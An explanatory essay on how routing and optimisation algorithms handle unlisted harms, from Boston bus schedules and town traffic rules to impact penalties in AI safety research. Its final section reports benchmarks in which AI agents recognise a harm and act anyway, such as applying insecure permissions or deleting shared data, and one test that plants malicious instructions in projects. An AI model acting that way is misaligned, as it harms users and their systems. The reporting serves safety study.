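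Avoiding contrails would still depend on humidity forecasts, which are often wrong at cruising altitude. If the predicted contrail would never have formed, the detour only adds carbon dioxide. When warming is counted over 20 years, avoiding the strong contrail is worthwhile on average if the forecast has at least a 5% chance of being right. Over 100 years, that threshold rises to about 19%. For the weak contrail, the threshold is 50% over 20 years, and over 100 years even a perfect forecast wouldn't justify the extra fuel.

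## Who decides what the algorithm should weigh?

An airline has to decide whether to count warming over 20 years or 100, even if it has better humidity forecasts. Similarly, someone has to decide how many extra minutes of driving are justified to keep a street quiet. Navigation app companies usually make this decision by default, by giving quiet no weight. School districts, towns, governments and the people affected have all tried to take over part of the decision, with mixed results.

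### Boston's school buses

Unlike any navigation company, Boston's public school district could choose the objective, set every bus route and even change when passengers had to arrive. Its leaders also had to answer to the public for the outcome.

*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that transport took up more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget. The district saved money by having each bus serve several schools in a morning, which works only if the schools start at different times. Suppose a district needs 300 bus trips each morning. If a third of the trips are for schools that start at 7:30, a third for schools that start at 8:30 and a third for schools that start at 9:30, 100 buses can make them all. If every school starts at 8:30, the district needs 300 buses.

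Boston had used those three start times since 1990. Schools were supposed to rotate through them every five years, but the district never enforced the rotation. By 2017, more than 74% of high-school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers, whose body clocks make it hard to fall asleep early. Poorer high-school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30, and elementary schools started later in wealthier neighbourhoods.

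The district first used an optimiser only to plan routes, which staff had previously drawn up by hand. The software, built by Bertsimas's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), assigns pupils to stops, joins the stops into trips, and links trips for different schools into a schedule for each bus. It prepares several sets of trips for each school, then chooses among them for all schools together. In the team's experiments, choosing jointly between just two sets per school performed 20% better than giving every school its own best set. Drivers on Pigou's two roads similarly lose time because each picks the road that is quickest for them, but the school district could carry out the joint plan because it controlled all the buses.

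The software's routes needed 530 buses instead of 650. The district took only 50 off the road in the first year, which saved almost $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the district used the algorithm two years in a row.

### The new start times

The next step was to let the software choose start times too. In outline, it looks for the set of times that minimises

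$$\sum_{S} c_{S,t_S} \;+\; \sum_{S,S'} c_{S,t_S,S',t_{S'}}$$

Here $t_S$ is the start time of school $S$. The first sum adds a penalty for each school's own start time, for example if a high school starts before 8:00. The second adds a penalty for each pair of start times, which is low if one bus can easily serve both schools. Policymakers can write several objectives in this form and combine them in a weighted average. Trying every set of times would take far too long, so the software repeatedly picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while keeping the others fixed, and stops when this no longer improves the result.

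Families and staff who were surveyed tended to favour school starts between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within a single school, so it would be hard to please everyone. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that each extra point on the survey's satisfaction score could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars.

The district therefore asked people about broader goals, and four emerged. High-school students should start after 8:00, elementary students should finish before 4:00, schools with many special-education students should get priority, and transport savings should go to classrooms. The district wanted to meet all four equitably. After exploring tens of thousands of trade-offs, it chose a plan with these projected results.

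| Measure | Existing times | Proposed times |
|---|---|---|
| High-school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| Money for classrooms | none | up to $18 million |

In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a policy of choosing start times by these criteria. When the district published each school's times, some families protested, and the district delayed the plan. The education news site K-12 Dive later reported that the district had tabled the changes, although the team kept working on the buses.

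At least two thirds of high-school students would have started later, judging by the projected figures. Many elementary pupils would have had to start earlier, some at 7:15, to free buses for the high schools. That is a large change for a parent who has arranged a job and childcare around a 9:30 start. School would also finish earlier, so someone would have to look after the child for more of the afternoon.

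### A bad objective or an honest one?

One reading of the protests is that the objective was faulty. None of the four goals measures how far a school's start time moves. Two plans could get the same score even if one shifted four schools by half an hour and the other shifted one school by two hours. If the disruption to a family grows with the square of the change in hours, each half-hour shift counts as 0.25, for a total of 1, while the two-hour shift counts as 4. The software could have included this easily, because the first sum already gives every school a separate cost for every possible time. Bertsimas and colleagues accept that the families' concerns were legitimate and say the district could add them as objectives.

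The other reading is that the objective was reasonable and the software only exposed an old trade-off. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, argued in the *Boston Globe* that people shouldn't blame the algorithm for doing what school officials had asked. The old start times were also bad for some families, but nobody had announced them all on one day. A penalty for changing start times would have protected the old ones, including the early starts of poorer teenagers.

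Both readings are partly right. Leaving out disruption was a mistake, and including it would probably have produced a gentler plan. But no weights could have given most high schools a later start, kept elementary school start times the same and saved buses. The protests don't settle how much disruption should count, because people are more likely to protest when they lose a convenient start time than to campaign for one they have never had. The survey had a similar bias, since response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged pupils.

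Bertsimas told K-12 Dive that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture". That is a fair comment on politics, but parents who see the big picture still have to find childcare. In their paper, he and his colleagues say that an algorithm lets leaders decide by an objective standard the community has agreed on, rather than by the whims of special interests. This claims too much, because people had agreed on a list of goals, but the plan depended on how those goals were weighted. Families learned what the weights meant for them only when they saw their own school's time.

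Nobody seems to have fought the new bus routes in the same way. The team, district and kind of software were the same, but the average ride time didn't change, so the savings came mostly from reducing wasted bus time, not at families' expense. Some rides may have become longer, but no large group was obviously worse off.

### Closing the shortcut

A town controls much less than a school district does. It can't edit a navigation app's objective, so it has to change the roads or the rules for using them.

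In January 2018, Leonia, a small town beside a bridge into New York City, closed about 60 side streets to non-residents at rush hour. A state judge struck down the ban later that year. The ban would have protected residents from outside traffic without slowing their own trips, but it would have reserved public roads for them.

Fremont, in the San Francisco Bay Area, banned turns for everyone at several key junctions at certain times of day, along the shortcuts that Waze and other apps were recommending. The city also put up electronic signs that read "Don't Trust Your Apps". According to ABC News, the bans made those shortcuts slower, and the apps stopped recommending them. The apps then found other shortcuts, some on even smaller streets.

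Hans Larsen, Fremont's public works director, said some drivers were so intent on their shortcut that they wouldn't stop to let people back out of their driveways. At the time, Waze recalculated its routes about every three minutes, so the city could hardly keep up by banning one turn after another.

A town also can't rely on a lower speed limit to keep through traffic away. Matthieu Casanova, a volunteer who has edited Waze's map since 2010, told AlgorithmWatch in *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets* that the app didn't use legal speed limits to find the fastest route. If he is right, a new 30 sign makes a street a less attractive shortcut only once drivers obey it and the recorded speeds fall.

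### Optimising against the optimiser

A town could do better by planning all its changes together. Kulynych and colleagues designed their protective optimization technologies (POTs) for outsiders in this position.

Their definition of an externality uses the idealised company that wants to benefit society but has only an estimate, $\hat B$, of the true benefit $B$. The company also cares about its own profit, and it chooses the settings $\theta$ of its system, such as the cost assigned to each road. Let $\theta^*$ be the settings it chooses using the estimate and $\theta^\circ$ the ones it would choose if it knew the truth. In both cases, it takes the Pareto-optimal settings with the highest social benefit, by the estimate or by the truth. The externality is the resulting gap in social benefit:

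$$\Delta B = B(\theta^*) - B(\theta^\circ)$$

In the village example, diverting 500 cars an hour saves drivers 300 euros and costs residents 500 euros, for a true benefit of −200 euros. A company that counts only drivers estimates a benefit of 300 euros and diverts the cars. With the true figures, it would leave them on the motorway, for a benefit of zero. The gap in true benefit between the two choices is therefore −200 euros an hour.

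This definition of an externality is narrower than the usual one. If each car costs residents only 40 cents, diverting the cars is best overall, and the gap is zero even though residents still lose 200 euros an hour. The usual definition would count that loss as an externality. The gap measures only society's total loss, regardless of who bears it. Kulynych and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They cite the economist Amartya Sen's criticism of maximising welfare without regard to its distribution, and say they struggled to express their proposal in terms of utility at all.

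Real companies may not want to do good, so the method itself assumes only that the company pursues its own objective. Let $x$ be what the system takes in from the world, such as the time it takes to drive each street, and let $x'$ be the same inputs after the town has changed them. The town solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \{\,C(x \to x'),\; -B_{\text{pot}}(\theta^*)\,\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, U(x',\theta)$$

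It looks for changes with a low cost, $C$, and a large benefit, $B_{\text{pot}}$. The condition on the right means that the company will respond to the new inputs by choosing the settings that maximise its own utility, $U$. The town therefore plans for the app's reaction, which Fremont apparently failed to do with its turn bans.

One use of this method is to find which streets in Leonia can be slowed at the lowest cost. For its inputs, the team estimated travel times on 661 stretches of road between 251 junctions from each road's length and type, assuming 25 miles an hour on residential streets, and added time for junctions based on Google Maps. The software checks every path through the town at once, so traffic can't just move to the next street there. With the largest slowdowns, of up to 75%, cars stay out of the town until the highway slows to 19 miles an hour, rather than 31.

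Kulynych and colleagues measured how much the changes would slow residents' own trips by finding the fastest route between every pair of points in the town, before and after, and comparing the average times. The increase was much larger when streets could be slowed by 75% than by 25%. No trip within the town can take more than 75% longer, since no street is slowed by more than that, and trips that avoid the chosen streets are unaffected. But the average gives every pair of points equal weight. If the slowed streets lead to the school and the shops, residents will lose more time than the average increase.

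### Where the traffic goes next

The benefit $B_{\text{pot}}$ belongs to whoever uses the method. In Leonia's case, it is 1 if no app sends cars through the town and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shortcut through one town passes 400 homes and the next-fastest one, through its neighbour, passes 100. If the first town pushes the cars out, fewer people hear them. If the numbers of homes are reversed, more people hear them, but the first town's benefit is still 1.

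Kulynych and colleagues suggest that moving a harm elsewhere can be worthwhile if it does less damage there. Someone has to count the people in both places to judge whether it does. A county or regional government could run the same calculation for all its towns together and penalize each solution for the homes beside every road. It would slow some shortcuts and leave others open, and the towns with open shortcuts would have good reason to ask for compensation.

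Without such a body, traffic will tend to end up in places that can't keep it out. Kulynych and colleagues warn that if several groups use these methods against each other, those with the most knowledge and resources will probably win. Trémuson, a French town of fewer than 2,200 people beside a busy expressway, has repaired its roads, added traffic-calming measures and threatened to ban lorries. Its mayor, Yves Orgebin, told AlgorithmWatch that drivers kept coming and that the town hall had tried and failed to reach some of the app companies. The sociologist Antoine Courmont added that some towns hesitate to change their traffic plans for fear of affecting their neighbours.

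Sometimes a volunteer decides. Waze relies on volunteer editors to classify roads, from freeways to ordinary streets, and its software uses the classes to calculate routes. When traffic jammed a crossroads every morning in Rungis, a town of about 5,600 people with an enormous wholesale food market, the mayor called Christophe Lautier, who represents the French editors. They found that the map misclassified some streets and took no account of a new bypass. Six months later, a town councillor said some residents and shopkeepers saw an improvement and others saw no change. The repair cost almost nothing, but Lautier couldn't have helped if the map had been correct and the town's streets really had been faster.

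### France tries to regulate the route

A national government can address the companies directly, and France did so with a law of August 2021. As the transport ministry explained in its reply to a question from the member of parliament Dominique Potier, in *Circulation routière sur les territoires et assistants de navigation*, the law gave navigation services four duties:

- show the traffic restrictions in low-emission zones;
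- avoid encouraging the use of private cars, or the mass use of secondary roads to relieve main ones;
- rank the routes they suggest by environmental impact, especially greenhouse gases;
- take account of all restrictions on lorries.

An implementing decree of August 2022 let the authority responsible for traffic classify a road as secondary if it wasn't meant for heavy through traffic, and record this in a national road database. Navigation services then had to take the classification into account, except during certain events on the main road, which included accidents, closures, roadworks and bad weather but not ordinary rush-hour queues.

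That design addresses one of the companies' better arguments, that elected authorities, not private firms, should decide which roads are suitable. It also spares small towns from negotiating with every app separately. Matthieu Le Masson, who ran the database project, described it as a one-stop shop for towns and companies. But the exceptions would have left villages unprotected when an accident blocked the motorway, which is when the detour saves drivers the most time.

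The central duty was also vague. The decree required services to "endeavour" to suggest routes that avoid the mass use of secondary roads, but it did not define how many cars counted as mass use. Since no single request amounts to mass use, a service that handles each driver separately could argue that it never recommends it, even if 500 drivers an hour get the same route. To apply the rule properly, the service would have to count the cars it sends down each road.

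The environmental ranking wouldn't have helped much either, since a ranking based on greenhouse gases could put a short route through a village first.

In May 2023 Potier told the government that local officials still saw far too many goods vehicles on secondary roads, and that apps still suggested the shortest or fastest route even when it passed schools and clinics. The ministry replied in October without mentioning any penalty. It said an online service then in development might let authorities see which of their lorry restrictions each app had included, and report omissions after a period yet to be defined.

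The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the decree about a year after its adoption, at the request of Coyote, a French maker of driver-assistance apps, according to Pujol (2026) in *Vos trajets avec Waze et Google Maps sont-ils vraiment plus longs ?* Among other things, the decree had required apps to offer a motorway route driven 20 kilometres an hour more slowly. Driving at 110 instead of 130 adds a little over 8 minutes per 100 kilometres. The annulment left the 2021 law in place but removed the rules on how companies should comply with it.

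The continued complaints are weak evidence about whether regulation of this kind can work, because the decree lasted only about a year, parts of the database were unfinished, and nobody appears to have enforced it. A fair test would need a complete list of protected roads, a numerical limit on the traffic an app may send down them, and access to the companies' records.

The European Union has mostly regulated the data that routing apps use. Delegated Regulation 2022/670, on real-time traffic information, has applied since January 2025. It requires road authorities and other holders of traffic data to make information such as speed limits, closures and access restrictions available in standard formats through national access points. This should make it easier for apps to respect a town's rules. But the regulation doesn't set a weight for noise or pollution, so an app can still recommend a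 route through a village if it is legal and fastest.

### New York puts a price on the road

Sam Schwartz, a former traffic commissioner of New York City, told ABC News that cities with app-driven traffic would eventually have to charge for road use at certain times. He suggested that cities could use cameras to identify cars registered elsewhere and bill their owners. New York now has a charge, but it applies to residents too.

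Since 5 January 2025, most car drivers have paid $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day, at most once a day. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, the state agency that runs the scheme, reported after the first year that about 11% fewer vehicles had entered the zone, or roughly 27 million fewer. The count is the agency's own and depends on an estimate of how many vehicles would have come without the charge, but a fall of that size is hard to explain by chance.

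The charge works without the app companies' cooperation, because drivers pay it whether or not they use an app. An app can include the charge when it scores routes or leave drivers to weigh it themselves. For someone who values an hour at 18 dollars, the 9-dollar charge is equivalent to 30 minutes. When that person drives from New Jersey to Brooklyn through Manhattan, an app that includes the charge should recommend a route around the zone if it adds less than 30 minutes and other tolls are equal. An app set to avoid tolls treats the charge as a constraint and will recommend even longer detours.

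Some of the traffic that leaves the zone can therefore reappear elsewhere. Before the launch, the official environmental review predicted more lorries on some highways through the South Bronx, where asthma was already common, and the authorities promised money to reduce the harm. The charge applies only to entering one area, so the edge costs of roads outside it still leave out noise and pollution. It also doesn't distinguish between streets inside the zone, so drivers who have paid to enter pay nothing extra to pass a school.

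The price also doesn't match the marginal-cost toll. Officials designed the scheme partly to raise money for public transport and planned to charge $15. Governor Kathy Hochul suspended it in June 2024, shortly before it was due to start, and later brought it back at $9, although the delay caused by an extra car had not changed. The federal government withdrew its approval in February 2025, but the state went to court and kept charging.

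These arguments took place in public. New Yorkers knew the price, which every driver could understand, and they knew whom to blame for it. A company, by contrast, can change the weight on a road in its software without telling anyone, as Google did for six months in ten American cities.

### Asking the people affected

In Boston, officials asked people for goals and chose the weights themselves. In *WeBuildAI*, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to let the people affected set the weights. They worked with a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteer drivers take surplus food to organisations that feed people. The software has to decide which organisation gets each donation. Choosing the nearest one saves the driver time, but one further away may serve poorer people or have waited longer for a delivery.

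The researchers recruited donors, volunteers, staff and people from the receiving organisations. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in things like travel time, poverty and the date of the last donation. A program learned a scoring rule from these choices. Participants could also write a rule themselves and then decide which of the two represented them better.

For every donation, each person's rule ranks the possible recipients. The software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a recipient more points the higher it ranks on each list, and recommends those with the most points. Participants felt that the rules represented their beliefs, and the researchers found that the method made the food distribution fairer. Building the rules also exposed inconsistencies in the charity's own decisions.

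The study involved one small charity whose supporters all wanted to feed people. Drivers and village residents have much less in common. The method also leaves someone to decide how much each group's votes should count. Researchers in Pittsburgh also asked the participants about this, and they gave the charity's staff the largest share. A navigation company would have to find the residents of every affected street and persuade enough of them to take part. Boston's survey suggests that disadvantaged people would be underrepresented.

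A vote also ignores how much each person has at stake. Suppose the 500 drivers and 200 villagers vote on whether to send traffic down the village street. Each driver gains 60 cents, and each villager loses 2.50 euros' worth of quiet and safety every hour. The drivers win 500 to 200, although the villagers together lose 200 euros an hour more than the drivers gain. If each group gets half of the total vote, the result is a tie.

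## Can a system avoid harms that nobody listed?

People can campaign against a harm only after somebody has noticed it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) asked whether an AI system could also avoid harms that nobody had thought to mention.

Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase of water because its designer rewards it only for moving a box. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but the robot might still short out a socket or damage a wall. They doubt that anyone could list every possible disruption. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield later used the same example to discuss contracts.

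"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests treating unintended damage as one problem across different tasks, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. It also predicts that unplanned changes will be harmful on average, since people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them. This assumption suits a tidy office better than a jammed motorway, where many changes would be improvements.

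### A charge for any change

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI system's reward in proportion to how much the system changes its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward for each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the action $a_t$, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state against which the penalty measures change. The function $d$ measures how far the world is from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference counts. Unlike a weight on noise alone, $\beta$ affects everything that $d$ registers, including things the designer never considered.

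Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot crossing a room, which can go around a vase and lose only a little time, with a robot making an omelette, which has to break eggs. A constraint against irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, however much people wanted it. A penalty would allow the omelette if it was valuable enough. If the penalty for breaking something is 3 points, the robot will break eggs for an omelette worth 10 points, but it will go around a vase if the shortcut saves time worth only 1 point.

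### How much did the robot change?

One way to measure change is to check whether the robot can still get back to the baseline state. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated worlds for testing AI systems, includes a test of irreversible side effects based on the puzzle game Sokoban. A box blocks the robot's way. The robot can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good, or a slightly longer route by pushing it to the side, where it can still be moved.

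Krakovna and colleagues found that a penalty for making the baseline unreachable fails this test. The robot can't restore the exact starting state even after pushing the box to the side, because pushing the box back leaves the robot on the other side of it. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty of 1, and the robot takes the shorter one. Breaking one vase would also get the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred would get no larger one.

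Their alternative is relative reachability. Let $x$ be the current state, $b$ the baseline and $N$ the number of possible states. The distance from the baseline is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \max\big(0,\; R(b, s) - R(x, s)\big)$$

In the simplest version, $R(x, s)$ is 1 if the robot can get from state $x$ to state $s$, and 0 if it can't. The formula then gives the share of all states that the robot could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

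Suppose a robot has to get from A to B on this invented grid, one square at a time and never diagonally.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | vase | B (goal) |
| empty | empty | empty |

The direct route takes two steps and breaks the vase. The route through the bottom row takes four and leaves it whole. The world has five possible states with the vase whole, one for each square where the robot can stand without breaking it, and six with the vase broken. The robot can reach all 11 states at the start, but only six after breaking the vase, because it can't mend it. The penalty for the direct route is therefore 5/11, or about 0.45, times $\beta$. The detour has no penalty because it makes no states unreachable. If the robot loses one point per step, the direct route saves 2 points, so the robot takes the detour whenever $\beta$ is above 4.4.

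Relative reachability penalizes breaking two vases clearly more than breaking one, but it can give almost the same penalty for breaking ten as for breaking a hundred. If a shelf holds 100 vases, each either whole or broken, it has $2^{100}$ possible states, ignoring where the robot stands. Breaking the first vase puts half of those states out of reach, breaking the second another quarter, and breaking the tenth less than a thousandth. Breaking the last 90 vases adds less than 0.001 to the penalty in total.

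Turner and colleagues developed a second measure, attainable utility, which looks at how well the robot could pursue a range of other goals. Krakovna and colleagues define it with $M$ arbitrary reward functions that have nothing to do with the robot's task:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{r} \big|V_r(x) - V_r(b)\big|$$

Here $V_r(x)$ is the most reward the robot could collect from state $x$ if it pursued the reward function $r$ instead of its task.

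On the same grid, suppose one extra reward function gives a point for every moment the vase is whole, and another gives a point for every moment the robot is at B. Each moment counts 10% less than the one before, so a point at every moment forever adds up to 10 points. The table compares the robot's possible first moves with standing still.

| First move | Value of the vase goal | Value of the B goal | Average change |
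|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still (baseline) | 10 | 8.10 | 0 |
| Step onto the vase | 0 | 9.00 | 5.45 |
| Step down to the bottom row | 10 | 7.29 | 0.405 |

The penalty for stepping onto the vase is more than 13 times the penalty for starting the detour. A small part of the 5.45 comes from getting closer to B, because this measure penalises gains in what the robot could achieve as well as losses. Relative reachability penalises only losses, though Krakovna and colleagues note that either measure could use either rule.

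In the shelf example, attainable utility could penalize each broken vase equally if every vase had its own reward function. But to write those functions, the designer would have to list the vases again. Designers use arbitrary reward functions instead in the hope that real damage will usually reduce how well the system could do on some of them.

### Change compared with what?

The choice of baseline can make a harmless system harmful. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The robot only has to reach a certain square, and touching the dish doesn't get it there any faster. With no penalty, it leaves the dish alone. If it is penalised for departing from a baseline, and that baseline is the starting state, in which nobody has eaten the sushi, it takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating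 it.

A navigation service that used last year's traffic as its baseline would have the same problem. If a new hospital opened, the extra cars on its street would count as a deviation, which the software could reduce by routing patients away from the hospital.

An inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing, solves the sushi problem because the customer would have eaten the dish anyway. But it creates another problem in a second test, where the robot's task is to take a vase off a moving belt before the vase falls from the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counts as a change, and the penalty continues for as long as the vase survives. The robot therefore collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

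Suppose a town rewards a navigation service for clearing 300 cars from a school street between eight and nine in the morning. If the town also penalizes the service all day for every difference from a world without it, the service can lower that penalty after nine by sending extra cars down the street.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at the same step. The robot is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, when it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. Without a correction, this baseline misses delayed harm. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing at that step also leads to a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project forward from both the action and inaction, with the robot idle from then on, and compare the outcomes.

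In the researchers' experiments, relative reachability and attainable utility both avoided interference, offsetting and the hundred-vase problem when combined with this baseline. The experiments used a simple learning program in worlds of a few squares. The researchers call avoiding these failures a bare minimum and don't claim to have solved the whole problem.

Doing nothing is also hard to define outside a toy world. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely stop. Neither could an app that half the drivers in a city are following at rush hour. The researchers suggest comparing the system with a policy known to be safe but not very good. For a navigation service, this could be a rule that sends everybody along main roads. That would be a sensible baseline for a village, but it would treat the noise at homes beside the main road as a given.

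### Noise leaves nothing broken

A street that is loud at five in the afternoon can be quiet again by midnight. The simplest version of relative reachability penalises only irreversible changes, so it gives this noise no penalty. A discounted version, in which $R$ falls with the number of steps needed to reach a state, does register temporary changes. But this version and attainable utility both measure what the system itself could reach or achieve, and noise outside a bedroom doesn't reduce a navigation service's options.

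A designer could add residents' sleep to the description of the world, so that a lost night counts as irreversible, but this would again mean listing the harm in advance. Amodei and colleagues warn that impact penalties can be very sensitive to how the designer represents the world. Their example is a spinning fan, which is either constant or constantly changing, depending on the representation.

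"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising a system's potential influence, to discourage it from getting into positions where it could easily do harm. For example, a robot with a bucket of water in a room full of electronics is a risk even if it never spills any. One existing measure of influence, empowerment, captures how precisely a system can control what happens, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit. Penalising empowerment could even give a robot a reason to break a vase now, to remove the option of breaking it later.

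### Five hundred small changes

Traffic noise raises another difficulty because each car adds so little. If the traffic on a street rises from 50 to 500 similar cars an hour, the average sound level rises by 10 decibels, as it did under the flight path with ten times as many aircraft. The 51st car adds 0.086 decibels and the 500th adds less than 0.01. A rule that ignores any vehicle adding less than 0.1 decibels would let all 450 extra cars through.

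A proportional penalty is better than a threshold, because the 450 small charges add up to the charge for the full 10 decibels. But with a stepwise baseline, the result depends on how busy the street already is. Suppose each decibel costs the residents 50 euros an hour, and each diverted driver gains 60 cents, as in the village example. The charge for the 51st car is 4.30 euros, so the software keeps that car on the motorway. On a street that already carries 500 cars an hour, the charge for one more is 43 cents, so the software sends it through.

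The penalty protects the street only below about 360 cars an hour, and above that the street keeps getting busier. Moving 450 cars back to the motorway would save residents 500 euros an hour and cost drivers only 270 euros, but a search that evaluates one car at a time never compares those totals.

Amodei and colleagues mention giving a system a limited budget of impact, which suits this case better. If a town allowed noise to rise 3 decibels above its level at 50 cars an hour, a service could send about 50 more cars an hour before reaching the limit. The town would have to fix the baseline at 50 cars and count the cars from every service together, or each company could use up a full budget of its own.

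### What happens to other people

Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding side effects is only a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities. If everyone likes a side effect, a system has no reason to avoid it. An impact penalty, however, treats a car shortening a queue for strangers and a car waking people on a street as the same general kind of change.

Alamdari and colleagues proposed that a system should instead consider how its actions affect the future returns of other agents, meaning the rewards they can still expect to collect. In outline, the system maximises

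$$r_{\text{own}} + w \sum_i V_i(s')$$

where $V_i(s')$ is what person or machine $i$ can expect in the state $s'$ that the system leaves behind, and $w$ is the weight on their interests.

Suppose a shortcut saves 100 drivers 3 minutes each, or 300 minutes in total, but creates a queue that blocks a row of driveways. Thirty residents who used to need one minute to get out now need 20, so together they lose 570 minutes. If $w$ is 1, the software rejects the shortcut, even if nobody has listed blocked driveways as a harm. It needs only the information that residents want to get to work and a prediction of how long that will take them.

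This approach also handles the sushi restaurant, since the customer's expected return is higher with the dish than without it. But finding out what everybody wants is difficult. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that practical systems were still a long way from modelling people well enough to avoid side effects in general. A designer also has to decide whose future counts, because the shortcut would be acceptable under a model that includes only the street's drivers.

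### The stated objective as evidence

Another approach, inverse reward design, treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a complete description of it. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), this method can avoid negative side effects to some degree.

Suppose a company tested its routing software only on roads with no homes nearby and found that counting minutes worked well. A score that added 5 minutes for passing homes would have produced the same routes in those tests. The company's choice to count only minutes therefore gives no evidence about whether homes matter, and either objective could be the right one when the software is used in the village.

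| What the company might want | Village score | Motorway score |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes only | 13 | 16 |
| Minutes, plus 5 for passing homes | 18 | 16 |

If the software considers the two equally likely and averages them, it still chooses the village route, which scores 15.5. If it plans for the worst case, it compares 18 with 16 and chooses the motorway. Uncertainty doesn't protect the village here unless the software is also cautious. Amodei and colleagues suggest making a system cautious by having it assume from the start that a random change is more likely to be bad than good.

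The method still needs a way to detect that passing homes might matter. If the software represents roads only by length and speed, it can't distinguish the village road from the roads in the tests. If it represents them in great detail, it may avoid a harmless road because the lamp posts differ from those in the tests.

A system can also ask people what matters to them. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) cites two papers on choosing the questions, one of which uses minimax regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available one, and a system using the minimax rule picks the question that minimizes the largest possible regret. In the village, choosing the shortcut risks a regret of 2 and choosing the motorway risks a regret of 3. Asking whether homes matter removes both risks, while asking a question that couldn't change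 the route would waste time.

Asking the user works well for vases and gravel roads but less well for externalities, because the driver can't say how much noise residents will tolerate and has a reason to understate how much it bothers them.

### Agents that can name the harm

AI agents built on large language models have a big advantage over the robots in these small simulated worlds, because their training text covers things like fragile vases and sleeping neighbours. They can often describe a harm that nobody mentioned, and several recent benchmarks test whether they act on that knowledge.

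Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks, split evenly among three kinds. Some tasks look harmless until the agent sees the context, such as sending a child an image that turns out to be violent. Others are ambiguous, and the rest are contradictory or impossible, such as turning off a firewall to make a computer more secure.

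The researchers tested nine models that companies released between September 2024 and August 2025. On average, the agents showed an intention to pursue the goal regardless of safety, feasibility or context in 80.8% of tasks, and they fully carried out that intention in 41.3%. Another language model judged the runs, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers in 93.75% of a sample of 48.

The researchers then added an instruction to pause before each step and reflect on whether and how to continue. The average fell to 61.4%, but the effect varied widely.

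| Model | Tasks with blind pursuit of the goal | With the instruction to reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 88.8% |

Some agents described the harm accurately and went ahead anyway. In one run, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that the file permissions the user had requested were insecure, named a safer setting, and then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000-gigabyte partition was unsafe and unrealistic on a 54-gigabyte disk, then tried to create it because the user had asked. A routing service would behave in much the same way if it modeled noise perfectly but left noise out of its edge costs, because the model would have no effect on the routes it chose.

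*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 from early 2026. It used 13 models as coding agents on 716 tasks in realistic software projects, and judged them by the commands they ran and the state in which they left the project. In 289 tasks, an attacker had hidden malicious instructions in the project. The other 427 tasks are closer to the vase problem.

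In 186 of those tasks, the request is reasonable and there is no attacker, but one way of doing the job is dangerous. For example, an agent can free up space by moving certain files or by deleting a cache that others share. The agents caused harm in 68.3% of these runs. In the remaining 241 tasks, something in the project, such as a note or a configuration file, shows that the obvious action would be unsafe. For instance, resetting a database is routine on a test system but disastrous on one that customers are using. The agents caused harm in 82.5% of these runs.

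These rates leave out runs in which the agent failed for lack of ability or refused when a safe option existed. Across all kinds of task, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a harm rate of 54.7%. Of all its runs, it completed 31.0% safely, gave a justified refusal in 7.7%, and caused harm in about 47%. Greater ability didn't always reduce harm. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed for lack of ability or refused needlessly much less often than DeepSeek-V3, but its harm rate was higher (79.6% compared with 72.4%).

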